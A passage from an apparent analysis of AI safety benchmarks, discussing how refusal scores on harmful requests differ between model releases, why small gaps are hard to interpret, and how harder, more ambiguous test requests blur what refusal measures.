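The newer model did slightly worse on all three measures, so the baseline ranked the two models correctly. They differed by about 0.6 points on plain requests and by 5 points in conversations. This resembles the Munich study, in which small differences near zero became large ones under attack. But the baseline would rank two models correctly half the time by chance. Anthropic may also have changed its requests between the two releases, as it did for some later models.

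The same summary gives 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview, 1.4 points below Opus 4.6. Anthropic had added a category on illegal drugs and reorganised others since its previous system cards. Such changes can shift scores by as much as the small differences between models, so some of the fall may come from the test.

Harder plain requests can spread the scores out again. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 includes experimental, more difficult evaluations of violating requests. FAR.AI's technical requests are another example. They separated Grok 4.5 from the other three models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored level with GPT-5.6 Sol.

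Harder requests are also less clearly harmful. FAR.AI's expert reviewers agreed less about the chemical and explosives requests than about the others, because a question with no stated purpose can have a legitimate use. If testers make requests harder through ambiguity, a lower score may mean only that the model's developer has a different standard for what to refuse.
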